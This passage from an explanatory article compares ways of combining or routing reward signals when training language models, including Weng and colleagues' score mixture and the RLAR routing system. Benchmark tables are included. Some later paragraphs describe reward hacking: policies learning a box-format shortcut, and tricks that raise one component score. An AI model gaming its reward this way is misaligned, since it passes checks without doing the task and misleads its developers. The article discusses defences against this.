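Suppose the pupil asks for an explanation of under 80 words that avoids the word "obviously". The tutor avoids the word but writes 95 words, so the code score is 0.5. If the rubric score is 0.8 and the overall score is 0.9, the reward is 0.73 when α is 1 and 0.65 when α is 0. Weng and colleagues lower α steadily during training because they think the overall score helps most early on.

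They tested each version of the reward on RewardBench 2, then used it to train the same seven-billion-parameter policy on the same prompts. They also trained the policy with a preference model from Skywork. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
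| No training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The full mixture did best on every measure, but the component that helped most differed between the benchmark and training. On RewardBench 2, adding the overall score to the rubric gained 7.7 points, and adding code gained only 0.4. In training, adding the overall score gained 1.0 point on IFEval and 0.5 on WritingBench, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding code then gained 3.5 points on IFEval. The falling weight on the overall score may explain some of this difference. Another reason is that IFEval tests the same sort of constraint that the programs check.

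The preference model did not improve IFEval, but on WritingBench it did better than the rubric and overall scores used together, and came within a point of the full mixture. On these results, a team that cares only about writing has little reason to build three scores instead of downloading one model.

The mixture seemed to tolerate a weaker component. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open Qwen model for writing rubrics, the rubric-only score on RewardBench 2 fell by 2.0 points, while the full mixture's fell by 0.6. They didn't repeat the training runs with the new rubrics. They also trained three other policies with the full mixture, and their average scores across five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points, though those runs had no single-reward baseline.

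In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested routing each query to a suitable reward instead of adding several rewards together. An agent built on GPT-5 reads the query and decides whether its library already contains a suitable reward. If not, it either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model or writes a checking program, and tests the new tool before adding it to the library. The researchers trained two policies on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation. The table gives averages across all the tests.

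| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best of three scalar reward models | 31.7 | 35.1 |
| Small generative judge | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| A reward chosen by hand for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge for everything | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR came first with both policies. When Feng and colleagues assigned rewards from its library at random, results fell on almost every test, so the choice of reward matters as well as the variety. But routing alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Sensible hand-chosen rewards (exact matching for maths, tests for code, a mixture of two scores for translation and a preference model for conversation) left the Llama policy worse than before training.

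The comparison with GPT-5 tests whether an assistant needs several rewards at all. Using GPT-5 as the only judge for every task came within two points of RLAR, though GPT-5 also graded the conversation test and half of the translation score, which may have helped it. Routing has a clearer advantage in compute. An 80-step run used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours with GPT-5 as the judge, compared with 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours with RLAR.

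RLAR's lead over the scalar models comes partly from answer formatting. One maths dataset required the answer after a row of hash marks, and another required it in a box. Qwen policies trained against the scalar models learned to use the box everywhere and scored zero on the first dataset. A simple format check might have prevented this without the rest of RLAR.

Feng and colleagues also compared the best single reward model on 400 RewardBench 2 items with an agent that picked one of 50 models for each item, and with averages of the top models' scores.

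| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.1 picks a model for each item | 90.4% |
| Average of the top 2 | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.9% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.5% |
| Perfect choice of model | 93.5% |

Adding more models made the average much worse, perhaps because the models score on different scales and those with the widest range dominate. The agent's advantage over the best single model is about 13 items.

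### The case against combining

Combining scores can hide disagreement between them. If the rubric, code and overall scores are 1, 1 and 0.1, their average is 0.7, the same as for a response that scores 0.7 on all three. The first response may meet every listed requirement and still be useless, so a person should probably look at it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't resolve such severe disagreements. A team can at least record each score separately and inspect the responses where the scores differ most.

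Each added reward also gives the model being trained something new to exploit. Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that both graders and rubrics can fail, and a mixture may contain several of each. RLAR's agent relies on what developers write about their own reward models, and those descriptions may be outdated or exaggerated. Checking programs written by language models are also a security risk, and Weng and colleagues advise running them in isolation.

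How much a model gains by exploiting one reward score depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a trick raises one of three equally weighted scores from 0.4 to 1.0. The average rises by 0.2, so training reinforces the trick. If the reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, and another score is already at 0.4, the trick doesn't raise the reward. Requiring every score to be high therefore protects against exploits better than adding the scores, but it also means that one mistakenly low score is enough to give a good response a low reward.

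Running several rewards also takes more work. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models, point out that the costs of labelling, scoring and maintenance continue after deployment, and suggest cheap or cascaded checks where volume is high. Each added reward also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, because the team no longer has just one reward to examine when the policy gets worse. Five rewards can form 31 combinations, and testing them all would take 31 training runs, even without varying the rewards' relative weights. Nobody is likely to do this at the scale of DeepSeek-V4 or GLM-5, so the best evidence about mixtures will probably keep coming from much smaller models.
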